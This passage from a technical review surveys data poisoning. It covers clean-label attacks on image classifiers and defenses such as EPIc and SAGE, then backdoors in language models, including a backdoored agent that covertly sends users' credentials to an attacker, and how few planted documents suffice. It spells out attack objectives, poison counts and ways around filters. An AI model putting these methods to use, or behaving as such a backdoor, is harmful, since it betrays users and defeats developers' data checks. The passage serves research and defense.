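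A random threshold avoids this. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that randomness helps classifiers in general. In the coin example, the learner could draw the threshold from anywhere within √η of one half. The attacker can then push the sample across the threshold only if the sample is within η of it, which has a probability of about √η. A badly placed threshold adds at most about 2√η to the error. For a class of VC dimension d, the extra error is about √(dη), apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better, even with more data. With d = 100 and η = 0.01%, the extra error is 10%, compared with 1% when a perfect classifier exists. The result holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random choices, because the distribution of the data is fixed before the learner makes them.

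These results also show when a given number of poisons is harmless. With b poisons among m examples, η = b/m, so Hanneke and colleagues' error becomes roughly db/m. This is small only if b is much smaller than m/d, the average number of training examples per group. The lethal dose conjecture makes a similar claim for each input separately. For 1,000 groups and √m poisons, ignoring constants, the formula gives no protection at a million examples, an error of 10% at a hundred million and 1% at ten billion. These figures are for a fixed number of groups, but d may grow with m, because larger datasets usually contain more kinds of input and developers train larger models on them.

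## Do robust training methods stop clean-label poisons?

In the theory of targeted attacks, an attacker can put anything into the training data, so the simplest way to change a model's answer on one picture, the target, is to add that picture with a wrong label. A clean-label attacker can't do this, because someone else assigns or checks the labels. Instead, the attacker has to slightly alter other pictures whose labels remain correct. The best of these attacks succeed against deep networks with 1% or less of the training data poisoned. Defenses based on robust estimation make the attacks less successful but usually also make the model less accurate, and researchers have rarely tested these defenses against attackers who plan for them.

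### How one picture changes the answer on another

Suppose the attacker wants a network to call a particular airplane a frog. The attacker picks some frog pictures and adds a small change δ to them. If θ(δ) stands for the parameters that the network reaches after training on the altered data, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\ell\big(x_t,y_{\text{adv}};\theta(\delta)\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the airplane, $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the label "frog" and ℓ is the loss. Goldblum and colleagues call this a bilevel problem, because evaluating any δ means solving a second problem, the training itself. Attackers can solve it exactly for some simple models. For deep networks they replace it with something cheaper.

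Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used feature collision. Let f(x) be the features that enter the network's last layer, t the target and b an ordinary frog picture. The poison is

$$p=\arg\min_x\;\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\|x-b\|^2.$$

The first term moves the poison's features toward the airplane's, and the second keeps the picture looking like the frog.

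The attack works best when a developer takes an existing network and retrains only its last layer, because the features then stay fixed. The last layer is a linear classifier with weights w, which answers "frog" when its score s is positive. If training gives the poison a score of at least 1, the airplane's score satisfies

$$s(t)=s(p)+w\cdot\big(f(t)-f(p)\big)\ge 1-\|w\|\,\|f(t)-f(p)\|.$$

The classifier therefore labels the airplane a frog whenever the two feature vectors are closer than 1/‖w‖. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a classifier of dogs and fish with 2,048 features and 1,801 training pictures. Because the last layer has more weights than there are training pictures, it can fit every picture, including the poison. They used each of 1,099 test pictures as the target, and a single poison succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from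 99.5%.

When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a small network on CIFAR-10, a single poison failed. The early layers adjusted until the poison's features were back among the frogs, and the target airplane stayed among the airplanes. To prevent this, they made 50 poisons from different pictures and blended a faint copy of the target into each. The network then classified a target bird as a dog about 60% of the time.

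Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, aimed at networks trained from scratch, where no features stay fixed. Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradient that the airplane would produce if it were in the training set with the label "frog". A training step of size α along the negative training gradient g changes the airplane's loss under that label by about

$$-\alpha\,g\cdot g_{\text{adv}}.$$

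If the two gradients point in similar directions, ordinary training also teaches the wrong answer. The attacker therefore starts from a network trained on clean data, computes the gradients $g_i$ of P poisoned pictures, and minimizes

$$1-\frac{g_{\text{adv}}\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{P}g_i}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P}g_i\big\|}.$$

This is zero when the combined poison gradient points exactly along $g_{\text{adv}}$, whatever its length. The attacker adjusts the pixels in small steps and keeps each value within a set limit of its original, such as 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the training steps are small enough, the gradient of the target's wrong-label loss shrinks to zero. The attack aligns the gradients for only one trained network, but they stayed aligned throughout training in a poisoned network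 that Geiping and colleagues tracked.

The attack succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and pixel changes limited to 16 levels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures, it succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the data poisoned and changes limited to 8 levels. Preparing those poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor. The attacker knew the type of network but not its random starting point. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, whose inner workings the attackers didn't know, a stronger version put the wrong label among the top five answers in all five runs, but in first place only once.

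### Why outlier tests find little

The defenses for regression and linear classifiers look for examples that are measurably unusual, such as those with large residuals. A clean-label poison differs from a clean picture by only a few brightness levels, and its label matches the image. Geiping and colleagues also found that, in the poisoned network's features, the poisons lay about as far from the center of their class as clean pictures did, and filters did little better than guessing at detecting them.

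Limiting how far the poison can move the model helps little either, since a targeted attack needs to change only one answer.

### How often the attacks work

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested whether published success rates held up in a different setting. They first reproduced four attacks in conditions close to the original ones, where the poison share ranged from 0.1% to 1.6%. They then ran six attacks under common rules, with a poison share of 1%, a limit of 8 levels and 100 random combinations of target and network. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10.

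| Attack | Original conditions | Last layer retrained, network known | Last layer retrained, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | not run | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not run | not run | not run | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
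| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

The two polytope attacks surround the target with poisons in feature space instead of placing each poison on top of it. Small changes to the original conditions accounted for much of the drop in the attacks' success. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7% when the attacker's planned target image was mirrored, which matters if the target is a physical object that a camera may see from any angle. Some of the original poisons also weren't really clean-label. For example, one frog attack had made a cat image unrecognizable.

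Gradient matching is harder to dismiss, and its average success rate understates how well it works on easy targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes by poisoning 1% of the training data. The average success rate was 79%. The attack worked in all eight training runs for 59% of the 900 image-class pairs, and in fewer than 40% of the runs for 17% of them.

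Xu and colleagues could predict which pictures would be hard to attack without running an attack. Their main measure is the share of training epochs, over many clean training runs, in which the network classifies the picture correctly. Pictures that the network learned early and reliably were the hardest to attack. For some wrong labels, the attack success rate was 47% on these pictures and 94% on those that were difficult for the network to classify. Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by the hardest targets. For a defender, the easiest targets matter more, since the attacker may be able to choose the target. The defender can use the same measure to identify inputs that need extra checks.

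### Trimmed-loss training

Trimmed-loss training applies TRIM to neural networks, using each example's loss under the current network instead of its residual. Shen and Sanghavi proposed it in 2019 for several kinds of bad data, including wrong labels. It relies on the network fitting good examples sooner than bad ones.

Trimming high-loss examples is poorly suited to clean-label poisons, because a frog labeled "frog" is easy to fit. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, tested trimming on two such attacks, gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope. They dropped the examples with the highest loss, or those on which the network was least confident, at several thresholds. Both rules discarded mostly clean pictures and left many of the poisons that made the attack work. In this test, they did not measure how often the attacks succeeded after trimming. An attacker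 who knows about trimming would hardly need to change anything, since the poisons already have an ordinary loss.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Another defense limits the gradient of each example. In a batch of B examples, training replaces the average gradient with

$$\frac1B\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)+\text{noise}\right).$$

The developer shortens any gradient longer than C to length C, which is Huber's ψ applied to a whole vector, and then adds random noise. Hong and colleagues proposed this as an empirical defense in 2020 under the name gradient shaping. (With enough noise, the same procedure also gives a formal privacy bound.)

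Clipping alone limits how hard a poison can push the model in one step, but not how often. With 500 poisons among 50,000 pictures, batches of 128 and 200 epochs, the poisons are used 100,000 times in training. Each use can contribute up to C/128, so together they could add up to about 780C times the step size if they all pushed in the same direction and nothing opposed them. Gradient matching is designed to align them, and it needs only the direction, so it also works with gradients too short to be clipped. The noise has to be large enough to mask this small, steady push, and it then also masks much of what the model would learn from the clean data.

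In tests by Yang and colleagues, clipping with noise cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 2%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 81%. In tests by Geiping and colleagues with a limit of 16 levels, accuracy fell by more than 20 points before the success rate dropped below 15%. The attackers in these tests made their poisons for ordinary training, without accounting for clipping or noise. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attackers can get around robust training methods by changing the gradient signals when they make the poisons.

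### EPIc: dropping isolated gradients

Yang and colleagues found that most poisons in a gradient-matching attack do nothing. The smallest set they found that could make the attack succeed on its own contained 8% of the 500 poisons, or about 40 pictures. When only the last layer was retrained, the share was about 90%. The attack can change each picture by only a few brightness levels, which for most pictures isn't enough to bring their gradient close to the target's.

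The 40 or so that do get close have to leave their own class to do it. Each starts from a different picture and follows its own path, so a few epochs into training their gradients resemble neither those of other frogs nor one another. EPIc, the defense that Yang and colleagues built on this, removes examples with isolated gradients:

1. Train normally for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. Compute a short version of each example's gradient, taken at the input to the last layer.
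3. In each class, choose a set of medoids, real examples picked so that every gradient in the class lies close to one of them. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data.
4. Assign every example to its nearest medoid, and drop each medoid that has no other example assigned to it.
5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few epochs.

Yang and colleagues compared EPIc with other defenses on 100 poisoned copies of CIFAR-10. Each copy had 1% of its training images poisoned, with pixel values changed by at most 8 levels. They trained each model for 200 epochs.

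| Defense | Gradient matching succeeds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 95.0% |
| Spectral Signatures | 10% | 93.0% |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.9% |
| Clipping with noise | 2% | 80.7% |
| EPIc, 10% medoids | 2.3% | 92.5% |
| EPIc, 20% medoids | 1.0% | 89.7% |
| EPIc, 30% medoids | 0.7% | 87.1% |

EPIc offers a much better trade-off between protection and accuracy than clipping with noise. On networks with only the last layer retrained, it cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy. Against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that also matches gradients, it cut the success rate from 79% to 12%, and accuracy fell by six points. The two feature-space backdoor filters also did better than one would expect from the poisoned network's features, perhaps because removing a few effective poisons is enough to break the attack.

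EPIc's theorem bounds the training loss when the developer drops examples, provided that dropping them changes the full gradient by at most ρ. Because the full gradient includes the poisons, the theorem implies only that training with EPIc goes about as well as training on all the data, poisons included. It doesn't guarantee anything about how the model classifies the target.

Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the defense, but their experiments used poisons made without regard to it. They reasoned that the attacker would need effective poisons whose gradients form clusters, that these would be hard to produce, and that starting from similar pictures wouldn't be enough. They left the choice of starting pictures to future work. An attacker who can add pictures instead of altering existing ones may have an easier way, which is to add two nearly identical copies of one effective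 poison. The copies would have nearly the same gradient, so EPIc would assign one to the other and probably keep both. Koh and colleagues used the same trick to get past a nearest-neighbor filter.

### Later tests

*SAGE*, published in October 2026, retested EPIc alongside its own defense. The table shows its results for gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with the same poison share and pixel limit, averaged over 20 poisoned datasets.

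| Defense | Attack succeeds | Accuracy | Pictures removed | Poisons among them, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 94.9% | 0 | 0 |
| EPIc | 10% | 87.9% | 19,405 | 58 |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 89.7% | 205 | 19 |
| Meta-Sift | 20% | 89.1% | 1,000 | 24 |
| SAGE | at most 5% | 89.8% | 844 | 482 |

Deep k-NN removes images whose labels differ from those of most of their nearest neighbors, and Meta-Sift removes the images it ranks as least likely to be clean. EPIc discarded 39% of the training set and caught 58 poisons. Discarding the same number of images at random would have caught about 194. This fits the claim that most poisons are harmless and sit in large clusters, but nobody checked whether the 58 were the effective ones.

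Deep k-NN removed only 205 of 50,000 pictures, yet accuracy fell by five points. Removing so few pictures can't explain that, so something else about the retraining probably differed, and it may also account for part of the drop in attack success. The two papers' results for EPIc conflict on Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of small pictures. Yang and colleagues reported that EPIc cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 40% to 0% on ten poisoned datasets. In the 2026 test, EPIc left the success rate at 30% and lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 55.7%.

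SAGE itself starts from extra information. The defender has 22 pictures that an expert has checked, two confirmed poisons and two clean pictures from each of the ten classes. A separate network, trained on other data, turns every picture into features. Each training picture i then gets the score

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}},$$

where j runs over the checked pictures, sim is the similarity of two feature vectors, τ sets how much the closest matches count, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean picture. The defender removes every picture that scores at least 0.5.

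Two known poisons were enough to find 96% of the rest, so the poisons do have something in common that a defender can find with a few examples to compare against. Those examples are hard to get. *SAGE* cites a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisons of this kind. SAGE was also less effective against four clean-label backdoors, whose success rates fell from 90–94% to between 13% and 46%. No attacker in these tests planned for SAGE, but the paper suggests that one might do so by making the poisons less alike, which would weaken them somewhat.

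### Data augmentation

Most developers already alter their training images at random, for example by cropping or flipping them, to help the network generalize. This technique doesn't come from robust statistics, but it disturbs the precise pixel patterns that clean-label attacks depend on. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that crops and flips, combined with the most common training algorithm, cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of Convex Polytope from 88% to 19%.

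Geiping and colleagues tested an attack designed to get past data augmentation. Their gradient matching attack succeeded every time against a network trained without augmentation, but 32.5% of the time when the developer used crops and flips. They then applied random crops and flips to the poisons while optimizing them, so that the gradients would match whichever version the network trained on, and the success rate rose to 91%.

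Stronger augmentation may hold up better. In 2021 Borgnia and colleagues reported that blending or splicing training images together weakens both poisoning and backdoors with no loss of accuracy. Neither clipping with noise nor EPIc achieved this on networks trained from scratch.

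## Is it the share or the number of poisoned examples that matters?

Robust statistics measures bad data as a share of the dataset, ε. The breakdown point is such a share, and the error bounds for medians, filters and regressions grow with ε. If poisoning followed the same rule, it would get harder as datasets grew. An attacker who needs 0.1% of the training text must plant 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in a corpus of 10 billion, but a billion tokens in a corpus of a trillion. Experiments on language models have found, however, that a few hundred planted documents can be enough to create some backdoors at every size tested.

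### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the best amount for a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, to separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds.

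The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the text the model generated, and an increase of 50 meant visibly damaged writing. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size and every amount of clean data.

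The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table shows each dose as a share of the standard training set.

| Model parameters | Training tokens | 100 documents (no backdoor) | 250 documents (backdoor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0004% | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.0003% |
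| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% |

No single threshold on the share fits these results, because poisoning at a share of 0.0014% failed in the smallest model, while a ninth of that share succeeded in the largest. The backdoor also formed at a similar point in training at every model size, after about the same number of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500 of them.

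### Language switching and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an unusual goal for an attacker, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after the trigger. They continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, for 300 steps with 0.1% to 5% poisoned data. The backdoor had similar success rates in runs with very different shares of poison, once the models had trained on the same number of poisoned examples.

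Souly and colleagues found one exception. When the poison was packed densely into a few batches, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of training steps that contain poison, so a second poisoned example in the same step would add less than one in a later step.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to obey harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 examples as in one of 1,000. They also taught the language switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which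 is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

The count is not quite constant, and it depends on other settings. With 1,000 examples, the number of poisons needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell to a sixteenth of its highest value. For the Llama runs, an automated search for a formula returned

$$\text{success rate}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count. Solving for a success rate of 50% gives about 17 poisons in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The required count grows like log log n, which is almost flat. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas would fit their data about as well, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets. The formula for the Pythia runs did not contain n at all.

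### How long the backdoor lasts

Clean training after the last poisoned example weakens a backdoor, at a rate that varies widely. The language-switching backdoor in Pythia faded slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean training. Backdoors that all started near 100% success faded at different speeds depending on how the poisoned examples had been spread out, with no clear pattern. When Llama was fine-tuned on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero.

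Training aimed at the unwanted behavior worked faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training almost removed it from Pythia. However, a real developer would not know which behavior to train against. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the full process of turning a pretrained model into an assistant, so the figure of 250 documents applies to models at the end of pretraining.

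### A threshold for hidden tool calls

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar threshold in a language-model agent that runs commands for its user. Once the date in its instructions reaches a chosen year, their backdoored agent does what the user asked but also sends the user's credentials to the attacker, without mentioning it. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of requests with the trigger.

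No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations installed the backdoor, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Attacks often succeeded with about 1,000 or more. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the count matters and the share does not. Their own figures for the share are less clear-cut.

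| Poisoned share of the data | Runs | Backdoor installed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 |

Apart from a dip at 35–45%, success rises with the share of poisoned examples. The experiment's design makes this hard to avoid, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold and the count and the share mostly rose together. With at most 3,181 clean conversations, 750 poisoned ones always make up at least 19% of the data. The experiment is good evidence that a high share cannot make up for a low count, but it doesn't show that 1,000 poisoned conversations would still work among a million clean ones.

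The clean data did strongly affect how often backdoors fired without the trigger. When there were at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned conversations were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden therefore needs clean data too.

### Backdoors that need far more than 250 documents

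A few hundred poisoned documents are not enough for every backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text, then used three further stages of training on clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program when it met a trigger. Their main measure gives the agent 32 attempts at each request and counts the attack as successful if any attempt contains the attacker's command.

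Neither the share nor the number of poisoned examples alone determines how strong a backdoor will be. With 0.1% poison in 100 billion training tokens, a model with 4 billion parameters had a backdoor success rate of 92.7% for one trigger, a type of file path that could turn up in ordinary work, and 10.5% for another, a rare string of characters. On a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. Both backdoors were weaker in smaller models. The first trigger worked on 51.9% of requests at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. A second set of poisoned documents, also at 0.1%, produced success rates of only 3.2% and 0% in the largest model.

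Most of the runs with less poison used the rare string, with one run per setting.

| Model parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share | Success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
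| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |

In the 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor almost vanished at a poisoned share of 0.01%. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave 20.8%, while both the larger and the smaller model gave less than 1%, so the results did not track the poisoned share or the model's size. The difference may be mostly noise, since three runs of the largest model at a share of 0.1% ranged from 3.8% to 20%. With 250 documents, neither trigger worked in any tested model. Hu and colleagues did not test the stronger trigger in the largest model between 250 and about 500,000 documents, so its threshold could be anywhere in that range.

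These results don't contradict the earlier ones as much as the counts suggest. The documents here averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contain roughly as much text as the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor. The behavior also had to survive much more training. With the stronger trigger, its success rate stayed almost unchanged, at 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages of clean training. The experiments do rule out the idea that 250 documents are enough for every behavior an attacker might want.

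### When clean data strengthens the poison

In some cases, adding clean data makes a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told an 8-billion-parameter model to always answer in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers contained only numbers, so the poison showed no sign of the trait, as in Phantom Transfer. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of chat prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

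Longer training doesn't explain the difference. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the full mixture took produced no German answers, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time. When the total stayed at 30,000 lists, German answers were most common when 30% of the lists were poisoned, at 58.7%, and fell to zero when the lists were all clean or all poisoned.

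Clarke and colleagues explain this with a ridge regression. Each poisoned example contains two features that could account for the trait, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the amounts of the trait that the model attributes to each. A poisoned example shows the full trait, which counts as 1, and contains both features. A clean example shows none of the trait and contains only the task. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, training minimizes

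$$n_p(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2+n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2+a\,b_{\text{task}}^2+c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2.$$

The last two terms are the penalty on large coefficients. They assume that a is much smaller than c, because the whole task is a more prominent feature to the model than a single name, so a smaller change in the model's weights is enough to attach the trait to it. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

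$$n_p(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})=(a+n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}=c\,b_{\text{trig}}.$$

The second equality gives $b_{\text{task}}$ in terms of $b_{\text{trig}}$, and substituting it leaves

$$b_{\text{trig}}=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}.$$

Take 10 poisoned examples, with a = 1 and c = 10.

| Clean examples | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
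| 9 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 99 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 |

Without clean data, the model could attribute the trait to either the name Michael or the number-list task, and the penalty makes it attribute the trait to the task. The trait then doesn't appear in the test, because the chat prompts mention Michael but contain no number lists. In the clean examples, number lists appear without the trait, so only the name can explain it. Clean data on unrelated tasks doesn't have this effect, and when general instructions replaced the clean lists, the rate of German answers fell back to 0%.

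Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples give 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples, close to the measured 0% and 72%. Because the constants were free parameters, only the shape of the curve counts as evidence. Similar effects appeared in a language model trained on archaic bird names and in a small classifier of handwritten digits, so the mechanism doesn't depend on hidden signals in number lists.

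The regression fails in other cases too. It predicts almost no effect from poison alone, but a different model learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean data. It also predicts that the trait should become more common when training uses 150,000 poisoned and 150,000 clean examples instead of 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean ones, but in an experiment with a misaligned teacher, the trait fell from 70% of answers to 26%. The regression also omits the training algorithm, although the model never learned to answer in German with plain gradient descent.

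### Why the count might govern

When an analyst estimates an average, every clean point pulls the estimate back toward the truth. The result depends on the balance between clean and bad points, which is their share. A trigger that never occurs in clean text has nothing pulling against it, so the poison is all the evidence the model has about such inputs. In the regression, more clean examples never lower $b_{\text{trig}}$. It levels off at

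$$\frac{1}{1+c/n_p},$$

which contains the poison count but not the size of the dataset. This also gives a minimum dose. With c = 1,500, 5,000 poisons can reach 77%, but 500 can reach only 25% and 100 only 6%, however much clean data there is.

This argument assumes that c stays the same as the dataset grows. If training minimizes the average loss plus a fixed penalty, as the SVMs did, then c grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the share matters again. For example, if c is always 0.1% of the number of examples, a poisoned share of 0.1% gives 1/(1+1), or 50%, and a share of 0.01% gives 1/(1+10), or 9%, for any dataset size.

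For neural networks, the corresponding question is how quickly a model forgets. In the runs with 13 billion parameters, the backdoor built up even though a poisoned document appeared only about once per billion tokens, so the model must have forgotten very little between poisoned documents. If models forget at a steady rate, even a slow one, the share should eventually matter in a large enough corpus. The number of poisoned documents needed has stayed about the same in corpora of up to 260 billion tokens, but many current corpora are far larger.

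The experiments with number lists already show a sign of dilution. When Clarke and colleagues kept 500 poisoned lists and added clean data, German answers became less common once the average batch contained less than one poisoned list. The gibberish backdoor formed even though poisoned documents were much rarer than that, and none of the studies explains the difference.

Another possible reason, suggested by Souly and colleagues, is that larger models learn from fewer examples and so make up for the extra clean data. This cannot be the whole explanation, because models at a fixed size of either 600 million or 2 billion parameters also learned the backdoor about equally well when the amount of clean data varied fourfold. That comparison is the strongest evidence that diluting the poison with clean data has little effect by itself, at least over that range.

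### How many planted documents reach the training data

A fixed count helps an attacker only if the planted text gets into the training set, and developers discard most of what they collect from the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much poison would survive if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's web pages. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their copies, and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

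| Stage | Share that passes | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

At this rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues put the likely range at 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. This may overestimate the effort, because most of the loss comes from pages without comments, which an attacker could skip. It may also underestimate the effort, because the 3.4% is the share of pages where the researchers detected comments, and moderators or spam filters could remove a stranger's post. The route also matters,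 since text placed through automated advertising never reached the extracted pages.

Combining the 0.13% with the figure of 250 documents is also risky because the poisoned comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents that planted the gibberish backdoor averaged 1,680 tokens. Gibberish is also easier to remove. Having a model rewrite web text before training, as some developers do, removed the gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

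Graf and colleagues tested such claims separately, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poison favored one company over a rival, for example in aircraft or vaccines, and made up 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens. At a given share, especially the higher ones, the shift in the pretrained models was about the same at every size, although the largest model saw 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. This looks more like dependence on the share. One possible reason is that ordinary web text also discusses these companies, so the clean data counteracts the poison. The effect may instead have leveled off with repetition, because the poison came from only 40 short texts per pair of companies. The slant in Phantom Transfer, which had no trigger in its main version, also followed the percentage.

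Fine-tuning then removed more of the shift in larger models, leaving about 40% of it at 65 million parameters but under 15% at 709 million. The backdoors in the agents, however, were stronger in larger models, so there is no general rule yet for how much of the effect of pretraining poison persists as models grow.

### What this does to a defense tuned to a share

If a developer finds a safe share of poison by testing a small model, that share may not be safe for a larger one. In the gibberish experiments, 100 poisoned documents, or 0.0014% of the training tokens, were safe for the 600-million-parameter model. The same share of the 13-billion-parameter model's data is about 2,170 documents, but 250 were enough to plant the backdoor in that model.

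A theoretical guarantee that a robust estimator tolerates 1% bad data allows for 2.6 billion bad tokens in that corpus, about 6,000 times as many as the attack used. The attack still succeeds because such guarantees provide little assurance about inputs that contain a trigger.

A fixed number of poisoned examples is harder to filter out of a larger corpus because it makes up a smaller share. Spectral Signatures needs a gap between clean and poisoned features of about 24 standard deviations when the share is 1%, and about 1,900 when it is 0.00016%. Web text also has no class labels, so a defender can't raise the share by examining one class at a time.

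Discarding a larger share of the documents helps little unless the filter ranks the poison near the top. If its scores are no better than chance, removing 0.1% of the documents removes on average 0.25 of 250 poisoned ones. The attack's success depends on how many poisoned documents remain. To get from 250 down to 100, where the gibberish backdoor failed, a filter has to catch 60% of them. If the attacker plants 2,500, it has to catch 96%. Training on a random subset of the data also lowers the count, but not the share, and getting from 250 to 100 this way means discarding 60% of the training data.

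The number lists show that testing suspicious data separately can also mislead. A developer who fine-tuned a model only on the 5,000 poisoned lists would have found nothing wrong, but would then have created the backdoor by mixing them with clean data. Such a test should include clean examples of the same task.

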